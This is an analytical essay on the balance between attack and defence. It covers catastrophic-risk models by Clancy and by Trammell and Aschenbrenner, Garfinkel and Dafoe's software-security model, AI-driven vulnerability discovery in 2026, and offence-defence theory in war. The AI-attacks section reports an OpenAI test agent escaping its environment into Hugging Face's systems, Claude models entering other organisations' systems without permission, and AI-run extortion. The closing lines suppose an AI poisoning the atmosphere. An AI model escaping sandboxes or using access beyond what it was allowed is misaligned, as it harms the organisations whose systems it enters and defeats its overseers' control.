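Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, easily executed and immensely destructive methods that are almost impossible to govern. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, worried that one almost existed. He said in a book by John McPhee that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read this and worked out the design himself. Such a bomb would still need plutonium, but learning that a simple method existed was enough to make a competent physicist look for it.

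Nielsen argues that ruin could be easy to cause even though it has not happened by accident. His reason is that natural processes are random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, so its inhabitants would have no reason to fear it. But once they had learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a spark, one of them could start a fire that spread through the sand and burned everything in its path.

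They could not have learned of the danger from their planet's long history, so Earth's long history is not much reassurance either. But the story doesn't show that such a recipe exists on Earth, or how likely one is. Nielsen treats that as an open question. He calls the optimistic alternative the "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which humanity is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even with today's limited policing and governance. He sees a range of positions between the two. Whether a recipe exists depends on the people it would be used against as well as the laws of physics. A molecule that causes a pandemic in one population may be harmless in another whose immune systems can deal with it, so defenders can sometimes stop a recipe from working without suppressing it.

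As von Neumann warned, useful knowledge is often hard to separate from harmful knowledge. Research that makes vaccines cheaper to manufacture might also make pathogens easier to produce. Governments can still steer research, and to some extent they already do, since American medical research funding roughly follows the number of deaths from each disease. But steering can hold back peaceful uses more than dangerous ones. Tabarrok's example is laser enrichment of uranium, which is useful for both power stations and bombs. If the United States banned it, companies that make reactor fuel would obey, while states that want weapons might carry on.

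### Growing knowledge as the main protection

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can solve any problem that the laws of physics do not make impossible, if they create the right knowledge. On this view, rapid progress is the best protection against unforeseen dangers. Tabarrok develops the idea with Bostrom's urn. In his version, one ball can affect how dangerous another is, so a good vaccine makes an engineered virus less threatening. He assumes that every black ball has at least one such antidote.

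Under these assumptions, drawing several balls at once is safer than drawing them one by one. Suppose there are ten balls, including one black ball and its only antidote. If people draw them one at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw five at a time, the two have a 4 in 9 chance of coming out together, and the chance of never having the black ball without the antidote rises from 50 per cent to about 72 per cent. Faster discovery also helps if civilisation can survive for a while without the antidote, since doubling the pace shortens a twenty-year wait to ten.

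Tabarrok assumes that every danger has an antidote, which is much of what Bostrom disputes. In the comparison, a society also counts as safe as soon as researchers discover the antidote, but in practice someone still has to make and deliver it. If doubling the pace of research produces the virus and the vaccine in the same year, people are still in danger until the vaccine reaches them. But Tabarrok shows that slowing all research equally is a poor way to stay safe, because it also delays the antidotes.

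### Clancy's model of science and its dangers

Clancy compares a world in which science continues with one in which it pauses for a year. The pause delays the benefits of science, but it also delays what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups can engineer new viruses and everyone faces an extra yearly chance, *d*, of dying from one.

He starts with a simple version in which a parent can delay the perils by one year from the day the child is born. If *d* is the extra danger of death each year and *U* is the value of a lifetime, the expected loss from not delaying is 2*dU*, because a child who dies in the extra year of danger will never have the grandchild, and both lifetimes are lost. The benefits of science come later and go only to the grandchild, whose lifetime is worth 0.125 per cent more through higher income and 0.261 per cent more through better health. The loss and the benefits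 are equal when 2*d* = 0.386 per cent, so the break-even danger is an extra 0.19 per cent a year.

The full model adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each future year *t*:

V = Σ pᵗ · n(t) · u(t), where u(t) = 2 + ln(y(t)/y(0))

Here *n* is the number of people, *y* is average income, and *p* is the chance of getting through a year without a change so large that past trends are no longer a useful guide. Clancy sets *p* at 98 per cent. The benefits take 74 years to arrive, so there is only about a 22 per cent chance that past trends will still hold by then. At first he leaves out welfare after such a change, assuming that pausing science wouldn't affect it.

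This gives his break-even figure of roughly 0.15 per cent a year, which falls to 0.13 per cent with a more realistic model of health. He uses the forecasting tournament to derive a *d* of 0.0021 per cent for the superforecasters and 0.0385 per cent for the experts. Even the experts' figure is less than a third of what would make the pause worthwhile, so his conclusion holds despite considerable disagreement about ordinary deaths.

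Extinction is different because it also destroys everything that would have come later. Clancy subtracts a further loss:

dₓ · (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − dₓ)) · V*

Here *dₓ* is the yearly chance of extinction during the perils, and *V\** is the value of the future after the present era. Because *dₓ* is tiny compared with the 2 per cent chance of leaving the present era, the fraction is almost exactly 1. The loss is therefore roughly the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the future.

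In the version with more realistic health, the other effects of a year of science are together worth a gain of about eleven days of the whole world's present welfare on the superforecasters' figures, and about eight on the experts'. The superforecasters' *dₓ* is 0.00016 per cent, so the extinction risk outweighs the gain only if the future is worth more than about 19,000 years of present welfare. The experts' *dₓ* is about 0.023 per cent, which lowers the threshold to 95 years. The economist Tyler Cowen once said he expected humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Someone with that view could want a pause in science on the experts' figures but not on the superforecasters'.

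The chance of extinction therefore decides the answer for anyone who expects humanity to last more than another century or so, and the evidence about that chance is thin. Clancy gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being closer to the truth. People who were better at predicting what others in the tournament would say tended to give lower risks. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, and the worst fifth put it at 7 per cent. Clancy also suspects that pessimists are drawn to the study of catastrophes. The third of participants most worried about AI also gave higher estimates for natural disasters, which are unrelated to AI. They put the chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14 per cent, while the least worried third put it at 0.01 per cent.

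These are reasonable grounds for leaning towards the lower figures, but they are evidence of the forecasters' general judgement, not of their knowledge of engineered viruses. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. The participants also answered in 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI, and that progress could matter a lot if a lack of skill is what holds attackers back.

A pause in science might also delay the benefits without delaying the danger, if researchers have already published the necessary biology and attackers are waiting only for better AI to help them use it. Clancy thinks this is as likely as not. He also gives even odds that faster science would shorten the time of perils by bringing protection sooner. Multiplying these chances together, he gets a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He acknowledges that even a 6 per cent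 chance could decide the question if the losses were large enough, and he would rather treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

### Richer societies and the price of safety

Clancy treats the yearly danger as fixed once it arrives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let it change as technology advances and people grow richer. They first assume that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, called the hazard rate, depends only on the level of technology. The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X), where *X* is the hazard rate summed over all future time.

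Faster progress reduces *X* by shortening the time people spend at each dangerous level. A century at a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year gives a 90 per cent chance of survival. If people get through the same stage in fifty years, the chance is 95 per cent. If progress stopped at that level, people would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. If technology never becomes safe enough for *X* to be finite, catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast progress is.

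This version gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. Technology at level *A* makes a certain amount of consumption possible, and the planner allows a share *x* of it:

C = A · x

δ = k · A^α · x^β

*C* is consumption, δ is the hazard rate and *k* is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly danger grows with technology, and β measures how strongly caution reduces it. Replacing *x* with *C/A* gives δ = k · A^(α−β) · C^β. If β is greater than α, a society that holds its consumption steady and spends all its new wealth on safety becomes safer as technology advances.

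Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. They explain that otherwise catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, and the speed of growth would make no difference. They therefore assume that protection can keep ahead of destruction if people spend enough on it, and use the model to investigate whether people will choose to do so.

That depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 2, doubling consumption from 1 to 2 units adds 0.5 to a person's welfare, doubling it again adds 0.25, and the total never exceeds 1. Rich people then lose little by giving up consumption and have a life worth protecting, so the planner spends more and more on safety. The hazard rises at first and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists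 have proposed for pollution. In the long run, with technology growing at rate *g*, the hazard falls each year at a rate of

(β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1) · g

If γ is above 1, this is positive and civilisation has some chance of lasting for ever. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

In their simulation, α is 1, β is 2, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2 per cent a year. The hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today, begins to fall around the middle of this century, and eventually declines by 0.4 per cent a year, halving about every 173 years. The chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by only 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the curve clear, so these results are illustrations. People also sacrifice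 a growing share of possible output. The share they consume eventually falls by 1.2 per cent a year, halving about every 58 years, though total consumption keeps growing.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, from the middle of the range used in macroeconomics, and cite several studies that put it above 1. Such studies infer γ from ordinary economic choices, such as how much people work when their pay changes. It is a long extrapolation from those choices to what societies many times richer than today's would give up to avoid extinction. Clancy's formula has welfare rise with the logarithm of income, which amounts to setting γ to 1. That is a common choice and does little harm in his model, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model it would make eventual catastrophe certain.

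There is some direct evidence that richer societies buy more safety. Clancy reports that health has taken a growing share of both spending and research in rich countries, and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But spending aimed specifically at existential risk is tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord put it at about $100 million in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work against smaller disasters. They also cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on these risks even by conventional standards.

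Aschenbrenner's original version of *Existential Risk and Growth* was less hopeful, warning that nothing could prevent an eventual catastrophe if risk grew too quickly with the size of the economy and safety research ran into diminishing returns too soon. It also treated consumption as the source of danger. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself, according to *Summary*, an online digest of his argument. In their newer equation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard depend directly on technology, which they believe answers his objection.

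Wealth may also do little to stop rivalry. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that even rich states may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest. The planner in the model has no rivals, so the model doesn't account for this fear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a related problem for an economy run by AI. If people fix the AI's values before anyone realises that growth is dangerous, the AI may underestimate the risk and do too little about it.

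Protection may also fail to speed up when dangerous technology does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve steadily over time, regardless of how fast technology grows. In that example, civilisation has a chance of surviving if technology grows slowly enough, but faster growth reduces that chance to zero. This resembles the future described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where research accelerates but institutions don't. The case for faster technological growth therefore depends on protection speeding up too.

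Finally, the danger may come from making discoveries rather than from having them, as in Bostrom's urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the hazard also depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If caution doesn't change, faster progress raises the total risk when ζ is above 1 and lowers it when ζ is below 1. When ζ is exactly 1, the total risk stays the same because people run the same experiments, only sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate ζ. In the newest version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite, so growth can also be too fast.

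All of these results assume that everyone complies with the level of caution the planner chooses, but in the semi-anarchic default condition some people don't. A rich society might therefore have to spend part of its safety budget on enforcement, but the equations do not show whether vaccines or freedom tags would reduce the hazard more for the same money.

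## How software security tests the balance of attack and defence

In software security, people can measure how well attack and defence are doing. Attackers and defenders search the same code for the same mistakes, and in 2026 artificial intelligence made both much better at it within a few months. Garfinkel and Dafoe published a model of this situation in 2019.

### What happens when both sides search harder

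Garfinkel and Dafoe ask whether the attacker or the defender gains if both invest more. They model a conflict with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success, E[S], for any investment *A* by the attacker and *D* by the defender. For software, they measure success by the number of "zero days" the attacker acquires. The defender here is everyone who wants flaws fixed, and a zero day is a flaw that an attacker has found but the defender hasn't.

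E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

*N* is the number of flaws in the software, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. "Min" means the smaller of two numbers, so neither side can find more flaws than there are. The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one flaw per unit of effort. If both put in two units, the defender misses eight-tenths of the flaws, so the attacker can expect 1.6 of the two it finds to be unpatched. At five units each, the expected number rises to 2.5. At eight it falls back to 1.6, and at ten it is zero, because the defender has found them all. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, and the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive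 scaling.

The effort an attacker needs follows the same pattern. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker needs 1.25 units of effort if the defender spends two, two units if the defender spends five, and five units if the defender spends eight. If the defender spends nine, the attacker has to find all ten flaws, and if the defender spends more than nine, even finding all ten is not enough.

In the model, fixing the flaws a defender finds helps little if they are a small share of the total, and much more if they are most of it. In a program with a thousand flaws, a defender who finds ten spoils only about 1 per cent of the attacker's finds. This is why a gloomier view once seemed reasonable. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that finding and fixing flaws does little good because attackers rarely rediscover the ones defenders find.

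Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, each extra unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last, and nobody adds new flaws during the search. They report that reasonable changes to these assumptions leave the basic mechanism intact. But the defender comes out ahead in the long run only if flaws are discovered faster than programmers introduce new ones.

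### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion. The border has ten points where an attacker might strike, with room for one unit of troops at each. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has two units, 1.2 of the attacker's units get through. With four each, 0.8 get through, and with five each, none do.

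Four conditions are together enough to produce this result. "Local defence superiority" means that full protection of any one point stops the attack there. "Defensive saturation" means that a defender who spends enough can fully protect every point. "Gap exploitation" means that at some lower level of defensive spending, the attacker can find a poorly covered point. "Aggregative success" means that the attack as a whole achieves something if it gets through at any point, and fails otherwise.

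Missile defence probably fails the saturation condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula for a ship under attack:

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

*A* is now the number of attacking missiles and *D* the number of interceptors. *P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and *Q* is the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. If *P* is 80 per cent and every surviving missile hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. The defender can't solve this by launching ever more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can coordinate, hover around a target and deal with several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

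They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so the model has little direct bearing on the weapon that Bostrom and Clancy fear most. A defender against pathogens might never be able to cover every gap.

### Finding a flaw doesn't fix it

In the software model a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a repair, called a patch, and then every user has to install it. The formula can be extended to allow for this, although Garfinkel and Dafoe don't do so. Let *q* be the share of the defender's finds that people patch, and install the patch for, before an attacker can use them:

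E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − q × min(N, D)) / N

If developers write patches in time for 80 per cent of the flaws they know about, and users install 75 per cent of those patches in time, *q* is 0.6. With ten flaws and ten units of effort on each side, the attacker now keeps four flaws instead of none. The turning point also rises, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker until each side's effort reaches about 8.3 units rather than five. If *q* is 0.5 or less, there is no turning point, and better search tools for everyone help the attacker until there are no flaws left to find.

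The speed of repair matters even more if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that such overlap favours the defender, and suggested that automated tools might increase it. But overlap also makes attackers more likely to know about a flaw that is still waiting to be repaired. By November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was seeing more cases of people independently finding the same flaw. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that such cases would be rare.

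### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that take advantage of them, with almost no human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

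The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. The model completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS. No earlier model had ever completed them all. The institute judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself.

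Anthropic withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave early access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. This was differential technological development on a large scale, an attempt to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers got a similar tool.

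The head start was short. In June, when Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to the project, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. That same month, a Chinese developer released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without supervision. The AI Security Institute judged it to be four to seven months behind the leading models, according to a review by the policy group Aspen Digital.

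The lead may have been even smaller than this suggests. Aspen Digital also describes work by the security engineer Niels Provos, who reproduced Mythos findings with older, publicly available Claude models by giving them better supporting software. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic won't release the details behind its figures. If Provos and Schneier are right, keeping Mythos private held attackers back less than Anthropic hoped, but defenders also had useful tools sooner than they realised.

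Von Neumann and Clancy discussed delays of about five years. Here the delay probably lasted months, so its value depended on how much software people could repair in that time.

### How much of the software people repaired

Some defenders fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that companies using a separate Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they were fixing their own code. But open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

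The backlog of unpatched flaws kept growing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but over those five months the projects received about 21 new reports a day and released about three patches a day.

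By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. This high rate suggests that most of the remaining candidates are real too, although the firms prioritised the ones that looked most serious.

The 6 and 12 per cent figures show that *q* can't be assumed to be near 1 for volunteer-run software, but they aren't estimates of *q*. They may be too low, because many reports were recent and a patch released next month may still arrive before any attacker finds the flaw. Some projects also make repairs without announcing them. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the software's developers release a repair, whether or not users have installed it, which may make the figures too high.

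VulnCheck, a security company, is more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. The ledger figure is probably an undercount, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. VulnCheck's evidence on the quality of the reports is more worrying. When Anthropic began sending some reports without a human check, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to decide on nine. One project is a small sample, but each false report takes a volunteer's time away from real repairs.

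VulnCheck also counted duplicates, which are findings the ledger marked as already known. There were two on 8 September and 1,670 by 2 November. VulnCheck blames Anthropic for waiting so long that others found the flaws first. The increase may also be good news for defenders, because some of the people who found the flaws first had already fixed them. It also supports Anthropic's claim that independent rediscovery has become common.

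The companies in Project Glasswing found far more flaws than Anthropic did in its own scans. They verified at least 129,000 from April to July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, which covers the same figures, notes that they came from only 33 organisations and puts the number of patches at just over 9,300. That is about one for every 14 flaws, although a single patch may repair several. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

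### The time between a patch and its installation

A patch protects the people who install it but can endanger everyone else, because it reveals the flaw to attackers. IAPS reports that the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its confirmed exploitation was 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These averages cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited. The latest figure may also be too low because it can't yet include flaws disclosed in spring 2026 but first exploited in 2027, though the fall is far too large for this to explain all of it.

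Defenders, meanwhile, became slower. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, which organisations have most reason to fix. According to Aspen Digital, the median time to fully resolve these flaws rose from 32 days to 43. A typical organisation may therefore be exposed for around six weeks after attackers start using a flaw.

Factories, power stations and waterworks are even slower to patch, because installing a patch can mean stopping the machinery. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run such equipment, in which only 15 per cent applied patches at least monthly. Some of the machines are so old that their manufacturers no longer write patches. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan conclude that defenders will probably win eventually where software is easy to check and patch, as with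 phones, browsers and large internet services. They recommend strict firewalls for cars, fridges and electrical transformers, and expect there may be a few years of constant hacks first.

In the extended formula, *q* may be close to 1 for a browser that updates itself overnight and close to zero for a water pump with twenty-year-old software. The same improvement in AI could then make the browser safer and the pump more dangerous.

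### What attackers did with AI

Some attackers were using AI before Mythos Preview appeared. IAPS describes a lone attacker who reportedly used AI in early 2026 to break into nine Mexican government organisations, taking hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. Hanson had asked for data showing that small groups can do more and more damage. This attack is some evidence of that because it would once have taken a team, though it is a single case and nobody died.

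In May, Google stopped an attacker who it believed had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, according to Aspen Digital. In July, the security company Sysdig reported what appears to be the first extortion attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish.

In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, an agent escaped from the test environment and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had not intended the attack, so the case is closer to Bostrom's example of physicists creating strangelets by accident than to his example of terrorists. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

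Hugging Face's response to the intrusion also shows a drawback of restricting AI. Its staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but safeguards against misuse blocked the requests, so they used GLM-5.2 instead. Aspen Digital argues that governments should concentrate on giving defenders better tools, because attackers can download open-weight models whatever the rules are, while defenders who follow the rules may lose access in the middle of an emergency. The argument is weaker for models well ahead of anything attackers can download, because restricting those can still delay attackers.

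Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced 442 of them and knows of two that attackers have exploited. That rate, 0.45 per cent, is roughly normal. In 2025, about 48,000 new flaws became public, and the US government added about 240 flaws to its list of exploited ones. The low rate might mean that Project Glasswing reached the flaws in time, but it would be much the same if attackers were too busy to use most of the flaws available to them.

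The second explanation would be bad news, because AI is likely to relieve the labour shortage that has held attackers back. AI may favour defenders in finding flaws and attackers in exploiting them. Once defenders can search whole programs before releasing them, attackers will have fewer unknown flaws to find. But attackers can also break into live networks through stolen passwords, careless settings and unpatched software. Many small businesses and individuals have been safe mainly because robbing them wasn't worth a skilled person's time, and an AI agent costs much less to use.

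The damage from cybercrime is still far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which includes a lasting fall of more than half in world output. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year, or less than 0.5 per cent of output, and even ten times that would be well short of the threshold. An attack that shut down electricity or water across a continent could be much worse than the average suggests, and people patch those systems most slowly.

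### Removing flaws without finding them

Defenders can also reduce *N*, the number of flaws an attacker can reach, for example by cutting off access to code that outsiders don't need. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a project in which Anthropic looked for such code in 25 open-source programs. The developers of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers securely, responded with a version that blocks anyone who hasn't logged in from reaching about 20 per cent of the code.

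If the flaws were evenly spread, this would lower *N* from ten to eight for an outside attacker. If the attacker and defender each spent five units of effort, the attacker would then expect 1.9 usable flaws instead of 2.5. The measure also protects against flaws that attackers have already found and kept secret, which patching can't do until somebody else finds them.

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. A computer can check such a proof line by line, but writing one has usually taken experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. If a proof covers every possible input, attackers will find no flaws of that class, however good their search tools become.

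A proof covers only the property it states, so it does not prevent other kinds of mistake or stop a user from giving away a password. People also have to install the proved version, so *q* still matters for the machines already in use. For new software, the easier AI makes such proofs, the stronger the reason to expect that defence will gain from AI in the long run.

### Whether to restrict cryptography research

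Encryption is harder to repair than ordinary software because a single mathematical discovery can weaken every system that uses the same method, and moving to a new method is slow. In August 2024, the US standards agency, NIST, published its first standards for cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers, and many organisations have still not finished adopting them.

A government might therefore want to stop AI companies from searching for weaknesses in encryption, or to keep that work within a small group. This would help if it gave organisations time to replace a weak method before attackers learned to break it.

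Keeping a discovery secret would be much less useful if somebody else soon made the same discovery, and nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. People increasingly find software flaws that others have already found, which is a warning, although a new mathematical result may be much harder to rediscover than a coding mistake.

Restricting this research would also limit findings that could give people more reason to trust the systems they are moving to, because researchers can't know before they start whether they will find an attack or a proof of security.

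A reasonable compromise is to keep the details of an attack secret while warning the people who must replace the vulnerable systems. Software companies handle ordinary flaws this way, but replacing encryption in banks, governments and old machinery takes years, and the secret may not last that long.

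## The record of war, terrorism and state violence

Nobody can rerun a war with different weapons, so scholars have to infer the balance between attack and defence from who fought, how long the fighting lasted and how many people died. Most of their work is about conquest, but a weapon can make conquest harder while making destruction easier.

### What scholars of war measure

The political scientist Robert Jervis made offence-defence theory influential in 1978. By his definition, offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jack Levy found in a 1984 review that other scholars used the term inconsistently, and they still disagreed in the 1990s. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, compares what a state can expect from attacking and from defending, and counts only causes such as weapons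 and geography. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, also counts alliances. He thinks conquest is almost never easier than defence, so he calls offence "dominant" when conquest is merely easier than usual.

By Van Evera's definition, the balance between offence and defence moves towards defence if Britain promises to help France against a German attack and Germany against a French one, even though no weapon has changed. Fearon objects that this comes close to explaining peace by the fact that states tried to keep it. His narrower definition suits the question of technology better, because a promise of help isn't a technology.

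Fearon also warns that a new weapon can seem to favour attack in general mainly because one army has learned to use it first. People often say that tanks favoured attack in the 1930s, but few military leaders outside Germany then understood how to use them. By the 1970s both sides in the Cold War had large tank forces, and scholars thought that the front between them favoured defence.

The attacker's goal matters even more. Fearon counts nuclear weapons as a decisive gain for defence, because no state can take over a country that can still fire its missiles after being invaded. Yet cities have no affordable protection against those missiles. Evidence about conquest is therefore a poor guide to the danger from the apocalyptic residual, whose members don't want territory.

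### Whether easy conquest leads to war

Van Evera argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Greedy states can gain territory more easily, and peaceful ones seize it because they can't defend their existing borders. Striking first also becomes more valuable. Suppose a state's forces are half the size of its enemy's, but a surprise attack would make them twice the size. If conquest takes three times the defender's forces, the attack changes little, but if one and a half times is enough, it could decide the war.

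He tested the theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, and concluded that all three cases supported it. He also found that the belief that conquest was easy did more to cause war than the actual ease of conquest, and that states imagined an offensive advantage more often than they had one. If he is right, exaggerated warnings about offensive technology can themselves make war more likely.

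Fearon found the opposite pattern in Europe. He treated long wars of attrition between roughly equal opponents as a sign of strong defence, and short, decisive wars as a sign of strong offence. Between 1648 and 1789, improved fortresses more than made up for better artillery. An invading army that marched past a fortress left its own supply lines exposed, so wars became strings of sieges. After Napoleon, armies could win much faster. Yet great powers fought one another only four times between 1815 and 1913 (0.04 times a year), compared with 20 times in the earlier period (0.14 times a year). The median length of wars involving at least one great power fell from four years to less than ten months, and the great powers' average battle deaths in these wars fell from 152,000 to 38,620.

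His explanation is that easy conquest makes war more dangerous for rulers. He imagines a state that values territory at the square root of the share of the region it controls, so it fears losing everything more than it wants to gain everything. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal odds, its expected value is 0.5. If victory, defeat and a stalemate that leaves the state with half the region are all equally likely, the expected value rises to 0.57. Strong fortresses make stalemates likely, so they can make a cautious ruler more willing to fight.

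Van Evera replies that this reasoning seems sound, but that there are very few historical examples of policymakers who called for caution because offence was strong. Fearon objects that alliances provide nearly all of the explanation in Van Evera's earlier work on Europe. Neither has much data. Fearon's contrast depends on only four great-power wars in the later period, and much besides weapons changed after Napoleon. He also notes that wars between great powers have become rarer but deadlier since 1495. The five in the twentieth century killed an average of 4.3 million people in battle in each war.

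Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that states do worst when offence has an intermediate advantage. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. If defence is very strong, a small army is enough to keep the peace. If offence is very strong, war is likely, but it tends to be quick and small. In between, states have to pay for large armies to deter each other, and any war that breaks out is longer and more destructive. A technology that helps attackers could therefore leave states better or worse off, depending on the previous balance. But a quick defeat limits the harm only if the attacker wants to rule the losers, which isn't the aim of someone who releases a deadly pathogen.

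### War deaths since 1400

Tabarrok partly bases his case for a stable balance on a graph of the share of people who died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate swings widely but has almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. He also notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell about a millionfold without a noticeable change in biological attacks. He tentatively suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker must also defend. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that only makes attack easier changes less than people expect.

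The death rate is a poor measure of the balance, because it also depends on how often states quarrel, how many join in and how long they fight. It could stay flat while the balance shifted in either direction. Critics of Tabarrok's essay pointed to large shifts that the graph doesn't show. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could break them, and machine guns and barbed wire later stopped attackers in the First World War. That war was also extremely deadly, and *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* explains that strong defence can raise the death toll by making a war last longer.

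Tabarrok could answer that the cannon's advantage didn't last, since engineers designed better fortresses. But that took generations, and a society destroyed in the meantime doesn't benefit from later defences. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes this point about a possible war between humans and AI, where a single temporary advantage could be enough. An AI that didn't need breathable air could also poison the atmosphere without having to protect itself. Tabarrok's explanation would not apply to such an AI, or to a human attacker who is willing to die.

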